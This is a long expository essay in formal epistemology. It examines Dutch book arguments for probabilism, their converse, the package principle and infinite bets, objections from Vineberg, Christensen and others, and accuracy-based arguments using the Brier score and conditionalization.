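You pay 70 cents and receive 60. You lose 10 cents whatever the result of the match, because whenever one of your tickets pays a dollar, you owe a dollar on the ticket you sold. If your quotient for "win or draw" were too high instead, say 0.80, the bookie would reverse every bet and you would still lose 10 cents. The loss always equals the difference between your quotient for "A or B" and the sum of your quotients for A and B.

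If Ruth is certain that it will either rain or not, she breaks the additivity axiom, because her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.02 instead of 1. A ticket on "rain or no rain" would cost her a dollar and pay a dollar, so the seller needs only the tickets on rain and on no rain.

The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains de Finetti's geometrical way of finding the bets. Ruth's credences in rain and no rain form the point (0.51, 0.51), and the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between the two outcomes, where the two numbers add up to 1. Ruth's point is just off that line, and subtracting the nearest point on it, (0.50, 0.50), leaves (0.01, 0.01). These are the stakes of a Dutch book, one cent on rain and one cent on no rain, which is the seller's original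 pair of bets at a hundredth of the size.

The method works for any finite number of claims. Call the person's credences c, the nearest coherent credences c\*, and the stakes S = c − c\*. In an outcome w, her net result is S·(w − c), the sum over all the claims of each stake times the outcome (1 or 0) minus her credence. This equals S·(w − c\*) − S·S. The first term is never positive, because c\* is the nearest coherent point to c, and S·S is positive whenever c is incoherent, so she loses in every outcome.

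### The converse theorem

The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because it doesn't rule out sure losses for coherent people too. Hájek compares relying on it to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when people who keep the rule will also die.

We therefore also need the converse Dutch book theorem: if a person's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients is certain to lose. Ramsey seems to have known this, but John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently published proofs in 1955. Kemeny's paper, *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, partly defended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap against critics who complained that he had laid down the axioms for inductive probability without justifying them.

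The proof for a finite number of bets is short. Suppose you buy a ticket on A with stake S at quotient q, where q is your credence in A. Because your credences are coherent, your credence in not-A is 1 − q. The bet's expected value is

q(S − qS) + (1 − q)(−qS) = 0.

The same is true if you sell, since selling amounts to making S negative.

Several such bets together have only finitely many possible outcomes, since the claims can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. Given additivity, the expected value of the whole set is the sum of the separate expected values, which is zero. The axioms also ensure that your credences in the outcomes are never negative and add up to 1. If you lost money in every outcome, the expected value, which is an average weighted by those credences, would be below zero. So you must break even or better in at least one outcome.

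In the football example, if your quotient for "win or draw" were 0.70, you would pay 70 cents and receive 70 cents, and you would break even whatever the result.

The theorem depends on what counts as a possible outcome. The longer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the normalization axiom covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, a person can satisfy all three axioms and still have some credence that a thing is both red and green all over. She will pay for a ticket on that claim and is certain to lose her money. The proof doesn't rule this out because the bet's expected value is zero only if we include her winnings in an impossible case. We could extend the axiom to all necessary truths, but no mechanical procedure can identify them all. Alternatively, we could count a loss as sure only if there is a mechanical formula for inflicting it.

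*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* also includes a stronger version of the converse, in which a coherent person never accepts a set of bets that might lose money and can't make any. This holds only if she has some credence in every possible outcome. Someone with credence 0 in rain regards a $1 ticket on rain as worthless and will give it away, which could cost her a dollar and can't earn her anything.

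### The Czech book

We have seen that if Ruth sells the two tickets instead of buying them, she gains two cents whatever the weather. The same is true of any Dutch book: if you reverse every bet, you get a set of bets that guarantees a gain. Hájek calls this a Czech book. It allows an argument that looks just as good as the original:

- If your quotients break the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients is certain to win.
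- If your quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients is certain to win.
- So you should break the axioms.

We can prove both premises in the same way as the Dutch book theorem and its converse. So if the Dutch book argument gives you a reason to be coherent, this argument gives you an equally good reason to be incoherent.

Hájek's solution is to consider a wider range of bets. Both arguments consider only fair bets, which have an expected value of zero by your own credences. But anyone who accepts fair bets should also accept favourable ones, which have a positive expected value. So we should ask what can happen to people who accept both kinds.

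The Dutch book theorem still holds, because the fair bets that together guarantee an incoherent person a loss are still available. Its converse also holds, because each of a coherent person's bets now has an expected value of zero or more, so the whole set can't lose in every outcome. There is also still a set of bets that guarantees an incoherent person a gain.

But a coherent person can now be certain to win. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.50 and someone sells you a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for 45 cents each, where the winning ticket pays a dollar. Both bets are favourable, and buying both guarantees a profit of 10 cents. So both coherent and incoherent people can have sure gains, but only incoherent people are open to sure losses.

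This restores the difference that the argument needs by describing bettors more realistically, since nobody would take a fair bet and refuse a better one. It does not settle whether being open to a sure loss makes a person irrational.

### Bets taken together

A bookie can exploit a breach of non-negativity or normalization with one bet. To exploit a breach of additivity, he needs several, so we have to assume that bets you would accept one at a time are also acceptable together. Philosophers call this the package principle, which says that the value you place on a collection of bets is the sum of the values you place on each. Schick objected to it in 1986, and Maher in 1993.

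The Stanford Encyclopedia's longer entry gives the example of a traveller who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would pay $2 for a chance to win the price of a newspaper to read on the ride. He would take either of two such bets on its own, but if he took both and lost, he would have to walk home. Hájek gives an opposite case, in which neither of two prizes would cover a bus ticket but both together would, so the pair of bets is worth more than the two bets' separate values added together.

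Placing one bet can also change the chance of winning another. Hájek imagines a man who is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. Each bet looks good alone, but his wife hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less likely to win the bet on her mood.

We could deal with the bus fares by measuring the payoffs in utility instead of money. But the usual way of defining utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility with coherent credences. Hájek notes that this proof is already an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book would add nothing. We also can't limit the theorem to bets that don't interfere with each other, because someone's credences might be incoherent only about claims where the bets do interfere.

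The package principle also comes close to assuming additivity. A win ticket and a draw ticket together pay the same as a single "win or draw" ticket. If you value the pair at the sum of the two prices, and you value things equally when they are certain to pay the same, your prices are already additive, even without a bookie to exploit you.

I think the principle is still reasonable for Ruth. The traveller has a reason to treat his second bet differently, because losing the first leaves him with only his bus fare. Ruth's first purchase doesn't change the weather or make her next 51 cents matter more to her. De Finetti took a similar view of the general case. He knew the assumption was strictly false, because people dislike risk, but thought it a good enough approximation when the sums are small.

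### Infinitely many bets

The package principle is much harder to defend when there are infinitely many bets. This matters because many mathematicians extend the third axiom to infinite lists of claims. This extension, called countable additivity, requires that if no two of the claims A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can both be true, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of the credences in each.

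De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage both denied that rational people must satisfy countable additivity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This rule prevents anyone from treating an infinite list of possibilities as equally likely. If exactly one of the possibilities must be true, the credences in them should add up to 1. But the sum is infinite if each gets the same positive credence, and zero if each gets zero.

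*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes someone with equal credences of this kind. God is going to choose one planet from an infinite collection, and the archangel Gabriel thinks every planet is equally likely. Satan numbers the planets and offers a bet on each one. On planet 1, Gabriel receives 50 cents if God doesn't choose it and pays $2 if God does. On planet 2 he receives 25 cents or pays $2, on planet 3 he receives 12.5 cents or pays $2, and so on. Gabriel's credence in any particular planet is at most infinitesimal, so he likes every bet. But if he accepts them all, he must lose $2 on one of them, and his winnings on the rest add up to less than $1.

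Lopez-Wild gives a general method for constructing a guaranteed loss. If your credence that one of the claims is true is greater than the sum of your credences in the separate claims, you will buy a ticket on "one of them is true" and sell a ticket on each. You pay more for the first ticket than you receive for the others, and you lose the difference because your later winnings and losses cancel out.

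This looks like a Dutch book argument for countable additivity, but in 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a series of bets that guarantees a loss even for someone whose credences are countably additive. You toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Each bet depends on when that happens. A dash means the bet is off.

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total, all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
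| Toss 1 | +£3 | −£4 | – | – | −£1 |
| Toss 2 | −£1 | +£12 | −£12 | – | −£1 |
| Toss 3 | −£1 | – | +£32 | −£32 | −£1 |
| Toss 4 | −£1 | – | – | +£80 | −£1 (after losing £80 on bet 5) |

Each bet has an expected value of £1. Bet 2, for example, gives you a half chance of losing £4 and a quarter chance of winning £12, so its expected value is −£2 + £3 = £1. Yet if you take all the bets, you lose £1 no matter when tails first appears. If it never appears, you lose £1 on the first bet and the others are called off.

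Nobody would call it irrational to have a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. Pettigrew concludes that being open to an infinite Dutch book is no sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues agree, and they don't think the problem is limited to betting. They imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever else she takes. But if she takes every piece, she is expelled. So there may be nothing wrong with someone who approves of each item in an infinite package and rejects the package.

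The standard way to block McGee's series is to require an upper limit on how much anything can be worth to a person. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to do this, because some preferences that seem sensible have no such limit. They imagine that Methuselah would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the extra life was long enough.

Lopez-Wild restricts the bets instead of the person's values, arguing that an infinite set of bets should count only if the expected value of its first n bets approaches the expected value of the whole set as n grows. McGee's bets fail this condition, because the first n have a total expected value of £n but the whole series is worth −£1. With this restriction, Lopez-Wild claims, a Dutch book exists against a person exactly when her credences are not countably additive.

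The problem with this restriction is that the expected values have to be calculated from someone's credences. If we use Gabriel's, the first n of Satan's bets are together worth almost a dollar to him when n is large, but the whole series is certain to lose him more than a dollar. So Satan's series fails the test too, and the restriction rules out the bets that were meant to show what is wrong with Gabriel. Lopez-Wild relies here on the dominated convergence theorem, but that theorem assumes countable additivity.

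An earlier condition, which Lopez-Wild takes from unpublished lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, avoids the problem. Freedman allows an infinite series of bets only if the running total stays within some fixed limit. This allows Satan's series, because Gabriel's running total never goes above $1 or below −$2, but excludes McGee's, because the sums at stake grow without limit. The condition gives the result Lopez-Wild wants without using anyone's credences.

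Lopez-Wild defends Freedman's limit on the grounds that real gamblers have only so much money and even Las Vegas casinos cap bets. But real gamblers can't place and settle infinitely many bets either, so this appeal to realism would exclude Satan's series along with McGee's.

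## Whether exposure to a guaranteed loss is irrational

For finite sets of bets, the Dutch book theorem and its converse show that incoherent people are open to a guaranteed loss and coherent people are not. But a person can be open to a loss without ever losing. Anyone who carries a wallet is open to pickpockets, and we don't call that irrational. A defender of the argument has to explain what is wrong with a person who could lose money in this way but probably never will.

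### No bookmaker and no bet

Ruth will meet few bookmakers in her life, and none of them will know her credences or be able to make her gamble. Christensen (1996) mentions this familiar complaint in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*. He also mentions a second complaint, that even if such bookmakers existed, the practical problem they caused Ruth wouldn't obviously show that her beliefs were bad as beliefs.

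Someone exposed to a guaranteed loss can also refuse to bet. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch book arguments, Susan Vineberg considers a defender who tries to rule this out by assuming that people accept every bet with an expected value of zero or more. She replies that this only gives the argument a false premise.

A sure loss can be a good deal. Suppose a person has credence 0.49 that it will rain on a certain day next year and 0.49 that it won't. For 49 cents each, she sells one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. She collects 98 cents today and pays out a dollar in a year. She is certain to lose two cents, but she has also borrowed 98 cents for a year at about 2% interest, which many people would be glad to do. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom pointed out in 2007 that the seller of a bet holds the money while the buyer waits.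 Someone might also accept a two-cent loss to please a nephew who runs the ticket stall.

### Forced to bet

In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to answer these objections by describing a situation in which a person must announce betting quotients and then bet at them, while an opponent chooses the stakes and which side of each bet the person takes. Only money matters, and every dollar counts the same. They argued that incoherent quotients are irrational in this situation, and that the ban on incoherence then extends to everyone else.

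Forcing someone to bet doesn't guarantee that she loses, though. Kennedy and Chihara (1979), in *The Dutch book argument*, objected that her opponent may not be able to find the set of bets that would make her lose, because finding it could require knowing a very complicated logical truth. He could also choose the other side of every bet, and then she would be certain to win. If she had reason to expect this, she would do well to announce incoherent betting quotients on purpose.

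Vineberg therefore considers a competitive version, in which the opponent also tries to make as much money as he can. If the person has to bet and the opponent makes no mistakes, incoherent betting quotients will bankrupt her, because he can make the stakes as large as he likes, so she should certainly announce coherent ones.

But what she announces doesn't have to be what she believes. Recall the person who must post odds on a statement that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Let her credence in it be 0.7, and suppose her opponent can work out the answer. She announces a quotient q for a $1 ticket. If the statement is true, he buys the ticket from her and she loses 1 − q. If it is false, he sells it to her and she loses q. Her expected loss is

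0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

She expects to lose 42 cents if she announces her real credence, but only 30 cents if she announces 1. So she should announce 1 while remaining 70% confident, because the best number to announce depends on what her opponent knows, while her credence depends on her evidence. Even in the situation that suits Jackson and Pargetter best, a rule about which quotients to announce doesn't establish a rule about what to believe.

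### Unproved to her

Mathematics is a harder case. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Suppose someone remembers from school that the theorem was unproven but that most mathematicians expected it to be true, and her credence in it is 0.9. She will sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. Because it is true, she is certain to lose ten cents.

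A bookie who had read the proof would know more than she does, so we would learn little about her from his profit. But a bookie as ignorant as she is could buy the same ticket, and she would lose just as surely. She is exploitable, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong, since her confidence matches her evidence. If she became certain on a hunch, she would be safe from the bookie but less reasonable. Having no opinion would also keep her safe, but Vineberg doubts that ignoring the evidence would make her more rational.

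One reply is that coherence is an ideal, and ideal thinkers would know every theorem. Vineberg finds this notion of ideal rationality unclear and suggests coherence may be one ideal among several. Someone who respects her evidence but doesn't try to check every proof may have balanced those ideals as well as anyone could.

Pettigrew changes the test instead, using an idea that Ian Hacking published in 1967. A Dutch book normally has to lose a person money in every logically possible case. On Pettigrew's version, it only has to do so in every case that she considers possible. The woman who doubts Fermat's theorem thinks it might be false, and if it were, she would keep the 90 cents. So she doesn't consider the bet a sure loss. Her credence that the theorem is false must still be 0.1, because exactly one of the two claims is true in every case she considers. Under this weaker requirement, people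 must be certain of a logical truth only if they can't see any way for it to be false. Pettigrew weakens the argument from the accuracy of beliefs in the same way.

This gives the right answer about Fermat, but it could excuse too much, because no credences are incoherent if people may treat anything as possible. Suppose Ruth considers it possible that it will both rain and not rain tomorrow. She gives this a credence of 0.02, and gives 0.49 each to rain alone and dry weather alone. Her credences in rain and in no rain are then both 0.51. Her two tickets cost $1.02 and would pay $2 if it both rained and didn't rain, so she doesn't think she faces a sure loss.

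Hacking proposed that logical facts bind a person only when she knows them. Ruth knows that it can't both rain and not rain, while the other woman doesn't know that Fermat's theorem has a proof, so the proposal distinguishes their cases about correctly. The drawback is that someone who never thinks anything through knows few logical facts, so few bind her.

### The loss as a symptom

Many defenders of the argument agree that the money doesn't matter, and say the loss only reveals an inconsistency that was already there. They can point to Ramsey, who wrote that someone who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented. He called this absurd, and only then mentioned that a cunning bettor could guarantee such a person a loss. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms took up this reading in 1980, and presented the laws of probability as conditions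 for evaluating betting arrangements the same way however they are described.

Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) gives the fullest version. In the football example, a win ticket and a draw ticket together pay exactly what a "win or draw" ticket pays, but the incoherent fan will buy the pair for 70 cents and sell the single ticket for 60, so she loses 10 cents whatever the result. Armendt calls her fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time.

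On this view, the objection that there are no bookies applies only to the illustration. Armendt doesn't claim that consistency is always beneficial. If an eccentric offers Ruth $100 to keep her credences of 0.51, taking the money may be rational, but her judgments will still be flawed. He adds that the flaw may be minor, and that a person who has it isn't necessarily confused or blameworthy.

This argument is better than the one about lost money, but it has a gap. Suppose the football fan would pay 40 cents for a win ticket alone and 30 cents for a draw ticket alone, but only 60 cents for both together. She then prices the pair the same as the "win or draw" ticket, so she hasn't given the same thing two different prices, but her credences still break the additivity axiom. Saying she ought to value the pair at 70 cents just assumes the package principle.

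Armendt replies by asking why she would value the two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values. Cases like the traveller's bus fare arise because dollars don't measure everything he cares about, so we can suppose the bets pay out in units of value instead. The natural remaining reason is that losing two bets feels more than twice as bad as losing one. But if so, doubling the stake on a single bet should bother her in the same way, and her betting quotient should change with the size of the stake. She is then rejecting a much earlier assumption, that she has a single degree of belief in each claim whatever the stake.

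The reply works only in one direction. Someone else might value the "win or draw" ticket at 80 cents and the separate tickets at 40 and 30 cents. Fear of a double loss can't explain this, because she values the single ticket more than the other two together. Armendt admits that the betting model doesn't rule this out. He compares it with paying more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks, and thinks such cases are hard to find.

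Vineberg instead objects that incoherence doesn't always involve two evaluations of one thing. Armendt's account fits someone who prices a ticket on "rain or no rain" at 90 cents, because that ticket is as good as a dollar and she wouldn't sell a dollar for 90 cents. A ticket on Fermat's theorem is also as good as a dollar, but someone who doubts the theorem has no way to see this. It seems wrong to say that she has a divided mind if examining her own opinions, however carefully, wouldn't reveal the division.

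A definition in Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015) may help. It counts a person as incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. In the standard definition of logical inconsistency, an interpretation can change the meaning of every word except logical ones such as "not" and "or". Whatever "rain" means, exactly one of Ruth's two tickets will pay, so she loses under every interpretation. But if "number" and "power" could mean something else, the sentence stating Fermat's theorem could be false, and the woman who sold the ticket would win. By this definition, she has made a mistake in mathematics or has gaps in her knowledge of it, but she isn't inconsistent.

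### Odds that cannot be fair

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to explain what is inconsistent about incoherent credences without appealing to what people would choose. For them, a person's credence in a claim is the betting quotient she considers fair, whether or not she would ever bet. By the Dutch book theorem, incoherent quotients can't all be fair, because some set of bets at those quotients guarantees that one side loses. So a person with incoherent credences believes something that can't be true, much like a person who believes a contradiction.

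People don't always consider their credences to be fair betting quotients. Some have no concept of a fair bet, and others can see that their credence isn't a fair quotient. If you know that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, your credence in it could reasonably be 1/2. But you also know that the fair quotient is either 1 or 0, so it can't be 1/2. The problem with packages also recurs, since a person can consider each of several bets fair but the whole set unfair. Patrick Maher argued in 1997 that Howson and Urbach can't explain what "fair" means without relying on preferences, which they had hoped to avoid.

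### Christensen's argument

Christensen agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but he thinks Skyrms and Armendt are wrong to locate the fault in how a person values bets. A fault there is a fault in her beliefs only if valuing bets in a certain way is part of having those beliefs. He denies this, because beliefs affect much more than the prices she sets on bets. Someone who becomes confident that there is a stranger in the house will feel afraid. An athlete who expects to fail may perform badly, and people who are confident that their medicine is effective often get better. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* endorses his point and adds that none of these connections is obviously more important than the others in making a state of mind a credence.

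Christensen also argues from the probabilists' own assumptions. Probabilists want to criticize a person who is more confident that she will have sausages tonight than that she will have either sausages or soup, so they must accept that such a person is possible. She has one belief without another that ought to accompany it. But then a person could also have a belief without the betting preferences that ought to accompany it. Nobody has given a reason to accept that the first kind of failure is possible but not the second.

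He therefore replaces the definition with a claim about justification. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet in which you risk $200 to win $100. This means that, other things being equal, the credence justifies you in judging the bet fair. If you dislike risk, other things aren't equal, and you may have good reason to refuse the bet. But the credence can justify the judgment even if you never think about betting at all. His argument then has four premises:

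1. If a person's credences break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at matching odds will inflict a sure loss on her.
2. Her credences sanction bets at those odds as fair.
3. A set of supposedly fair odds that allows a sure loss is defective.
4. If a person's beliefs sanction each of the odds in a defective set, her beliefs are defective.

Incoherent credences are therefore defective, even if nobody ever offers a bet.

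Maher objected that Christensen hadn't explained what "other things being equal" covers. If the odds are defective only because other things weren't equal, the beliefs may be fine. Maher also thought the argument needed an extra premise, that beliefs which sanction two bets separately also sanction them together. A defender can't support that premise with the additivity axiom, because additivity is what the argument is meant to prove.

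Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, answers that his argument is about sets of odds and doesn't include the extra premise. But he accepts that a related problem arises because the value of something depends on what you already have. A hungry person might pay a lot for a roast duck, but not for a second one. The same is true of the prizes in bets, so a person's beliefs can sanction several bets that would together leave her worse off, even if nothing is wrong with those beliefs.

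He solves this by restricting the argument to what he calls a simple agent, who values only money and values her millionth dollar as much as her first. He used the same device in a 2004 book. For a simple agent, no bet can change what another bet's prize is worth, so the argument doesn't need an "other things being equal" condition. If her credence in a claim is 2/3, she should consider it fair to win $1 if the claim is true and lose $2 if it is false, and also fair to lose $100 if it is true and win $200 if it is false. Since she values only money, a set of odds that is certain to leave her with less of it is defective by her own standard.

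A simple agent with credence 1/3 in a claim and 1/3 in its negation sells a $1 ticket on each at matching odds. She collects about 67 cents and pays out a dollar whichever is true. If someone insists that her beliefs are all right, Christensen can't appeal to additivity, so he appeals to a more general intuition that beliefs ought to fit together. He thinks this would persuade people who have never heard of the additivity axiom.

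It probably would, but Hedden's objection also applies to simple agents. By his method, this agent should value each ticket at 50 cents, so selling both at that price will cost her nothing. Christensen still needs to explain why her credence of 1/3 justifies a price of 33 cents instead.

### Whether the beliefs are to blame

There are no simple agents, so Christensen has to extend his conclusion to everyone else. He compares the simple agent's preferences to a diagnostic device that reveals a defect already in her beliefs, and he sees no reason to think that a person with more complicated values would be free of it.

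Vineberg thinks this step is invalid. Beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the argument shows at most that incoherent beliefs combine badly with a simple agent's preferences. The same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences, just as peanuts make people with a peanut allergy ill but aren't bad food in general. Vineberg also doubts that the beliefs must be irrational even for a simple agent. If bookies always gave her the winning side, her incoherence would bring her money, which is all she wants.

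The point about generous bookies doesn't hurt Christensen's argument much. As Vineberg accepts, Christensen is looking for a logical defect, not claiming that coherence is profitable. The objection about combinations is more serious. Christensen mentions that we could do without simple agents if each bet paid out in goods worth a fixed amount to the person when she receives them. Someone who cares about ducks, friends and music could then face a Dutch book too. This goes a long way towards showing that the defect doesn't depend on a peculiar love of money. But the argument still depends on the person having preferences of some sort, and on her credences being the right guide to what she should pay.

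Maher recommended abandoning the Dutch book argument and relying instead on a theorem, proved by Savage and others, that some coherent set of credences fits anyone whose preferences are orderly enough. In Maher's view, credences are just a device for interpreting preferences, so if a coherent set fits a person's preferences perfectly, those are her credences. Christensen replies that the set could fit her choices perfectly but her fears, hopes and inferences badly, so her real credences might still be incoherent. Lyle Zynda has argued that some incoherent set would fit even her preferences equally well, if we combined it with her utilities by an unusual rule.

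Christensen would keep the theorem but replace Maher's account of belief with the norm that an ideally rational person prefers winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true exactly when she considers B more probable. This covers all rational people, whatever they value, but it requires demanding conditions on preferences that some philosophers reject. He thinks neither argument is close to a knockdown argument for probabilism, and that different people will reasonably find one or the other more persuasive.

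### The fault that remains

Vineberg thinks one version of the Dutch book argument succeeds. It assumes that a person uses her credences to weight outcomes in the standard way when she evaluates her options, and that the bets pay out in utility. If her credences are incoherent, she will judge each bet in some set to be fair even though the bets together guarantee a loss, so her way of evaluating options defeats itself.

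The fault is in Ruth's evaluations rather than their consequences. She has it whatever goods she likes, even if she refuses to bet or no bookie would take the other side.

The case against Ruth depends heavily on assumptions about how credences relate to the value of bets. Under Hedden's method of pricing bets, she values each ticket at 50 cents and has no fault. Even if we insist on the standard method, we would need a separate argument that rationality requires credences to guide evaluations, and Vineberg sees little to suggest that it does. The woman who doubts Fermat's theorem also has the fault, since she values a guaranteed dollar at 90 cents. To call her irrational, we would need to show that she should have corrected it, which she could have done only by learning of the proof or by becoming certain without it.

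## Judging beliefs by accuracy instead of bets

Ruth values each of her tickets at 50 cents under Hedden's method of pricing, so she escapes the Dutch book while keeping her credences of 0.51. She couldn't escape this way if the test didn't involve prices. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) proposes such a test, which counts credences as faulty if some other credences are certain to be closer to the truth. Joyce agrees with Skyrms that a Dutch book reveals inconsistent preferences, but he thinks it doesn't make clear what is wrong with the beliefs.

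A full belief is either right or wrong, and being close doesn't make it any less wrong. Joyce thinks degrees of belief are more like estimates. Someone guessing how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten attempts wants the exact number, but someone estimating it wants to be close, so 3.27 can be a sensible estimate even though nobody gets 3.27 hits. On this view, a credence is an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

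### Closer to the truth in every case

The best-known measure of closeness is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For each claim, take the difference between the credence and the truth value and square it, then add up the results. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. (Some writers divide by the number of claims, which makes no difference when the list of claims is fixed.)

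Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, her score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If A is false, the two terms swap and the score is still 0.52. Someone with credence 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. So the first person can work out, without learning whether A is true, that the second is closer to the truth. Philosophers say that the second person's credences accuracy-dominate the first person's. Ruth's score is 0.5002, so she is dominated too, though by only 0.0002.

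The proof that this happens to every incoherent person reuses de Finetti's geometry from the Dutch book theorem, where c stands for her credences, c\* for the nearest coherent ones, and S = c − c\* for the stakes of the losing bets. In outcome w, moving from c to c\* lowers her Brier score by

S·S − 2S·(w − c\*).

Her loss on the bets is the same expression without the 2, and it is positive in every outcome for the same reason. So one subtraction gives both the losing bets and the more accurate credences. In Ruth's case S·(w − c\*) is zero, so her loss in dollars and the improvement in her score both equal 0.0002.

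Coherent credences are never dominated. If your credence in A is p and your credence in not-A is 1 − p, the score you expect from having a credence of x in A is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest when x = p. You expect your own credence to be more accurate than any other. If some alternative were at least as accurate in every case, you would have to expect it to do at least as well, and you don't. Measures with this property are called strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), which Pettigrew revised in 2023, gives the general result. On any continuous and strictly proper measure, some coherent credences dominate every incoherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

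De Finetti and Savage already had the theorem for squared penalties, but they used it in a game played for money. A player who cares only about money receives a dollar, reports a number for each claim, and pays back a penalty equal to the average Brier score. If she reports 0.6 for A and 0.2 for not-A, she pays back 10 cents if A is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved her a cent either way. Joyce keeps the mathematics but measures the penalty in inaccuracy instead of cents. As he points out, he must therefore show that the penalty really measures inaccuracy, because otherwise a person who wants to be accurate has no reason to care about it. De Finetti could choose any penalty he liked, because his player always wants to avoid losing money.

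### Planning for new evidence

The same approach supports conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs. It says that when you learn E, your new credence in A should be your old credence in A given E, which is your old credence in "A and E" divided by your old credence in E. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that this is the only updating rule that maximizes expected accuracy if the accuracy measure meets certain conditions.

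An example from Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) shows how this works. Alice thinks her baseball team has a 0.75 chance of winning tonight if Jake pitches and a 0.25 chance if he doesn't. She is 50% confident that he will pitch, and she is about to look it up. Suppose she plans to adopt credence x in a win if Jake is pitching and 1 − x if he isn't. Her expected Brier score for the claim that her team will win is then

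0.1875 + (x − 0.75)².

If she conditionalizes, x is 0.75 and she expects a score of 0.1875. If she plans to ignore the news and stay at 0.5, she expects a worse score of 0.25. She also expects 0.25 if she plans to become certain of a win or a defeat, depending on the news.

The general proof takes each possible piece of evidence separately. Within the cases where Jake pitches, Alice's credences are in the same proportions as her credences conditional on his pitching, and strict propriety guarantees that those conditional credences are the best ones to adopt there. The same holds for the cases where he doesn't pitch, and adding the two parts gives the result. The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out these steps for choices of any kind. Peter M. Brown proved that version in 1976, so the accuracy result is a special case of a theorem about ordinary decisions.

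The theorem evaluates plans using Alice's credences before she looks, and it doesn't show that she must carry out her plan afterwards. In 2010, Leitgeb and Pettigrew tried to fill this gap by arguing that once the evidence is in, a person should pick the credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from her old credences over only the cases in which the evidence is true. Pettigrew later gave up this argument, but he returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). A critic can object that weighting the remaining cases by one's old credences is already most of what conditionalization requires.

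In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Briggs and Pettigrew argue for conditionalization without using expected values. They add the accuracy of a person's present credences to the accuracy of the credences she plans to have. If she plans to do anything other than conditionalize, some other combination of present credences and plan has a higher total accuracy in every possible case. There are also betting arguments for conditionalization, which use bets placed at different times.

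### Which measure of accuracy

All these results need a strictly proper measure, and some natural measures are not strictly proper, including the most obvious one, which adds up the differences without squaring them. Levinstein illustrates the problem with an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone who draws one at random and has credence 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, a total of 4/3. Someone with credence 0 in all three colours is off by 1 on the colour drawn and by nothing on the others, a total of 1. So the second person counts as more accurate whichever ball is drawn, although she is certain that it won't be red, green or blue. If the differences are squared, she is off by 1 and the first person by only 2/3, so the first person counts as more accurate.

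The absurd result is a good reason to reject plain differences, but it is not obvious that the reason has to do with accuracy. Joyce's 1998 argument used a set of axioms to restrict the measures. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objected that two of these axioms are implausible and that the argument fails without them. In 2009 Joyce argued instead that for any coherent credences there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. If a measure allowed a person with that evidence to regard other credences as equally good, she could rationally switch, so hers would not have been the only rational response. Hájek criticized this argument and Pettigrew defended it. Joyce's argument explains what is wrong in the urn case, where the known chances make 1/3 the right credence in each colour, but the explanation rests on a judgment about evidence that comes before any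 measure of accuracy.

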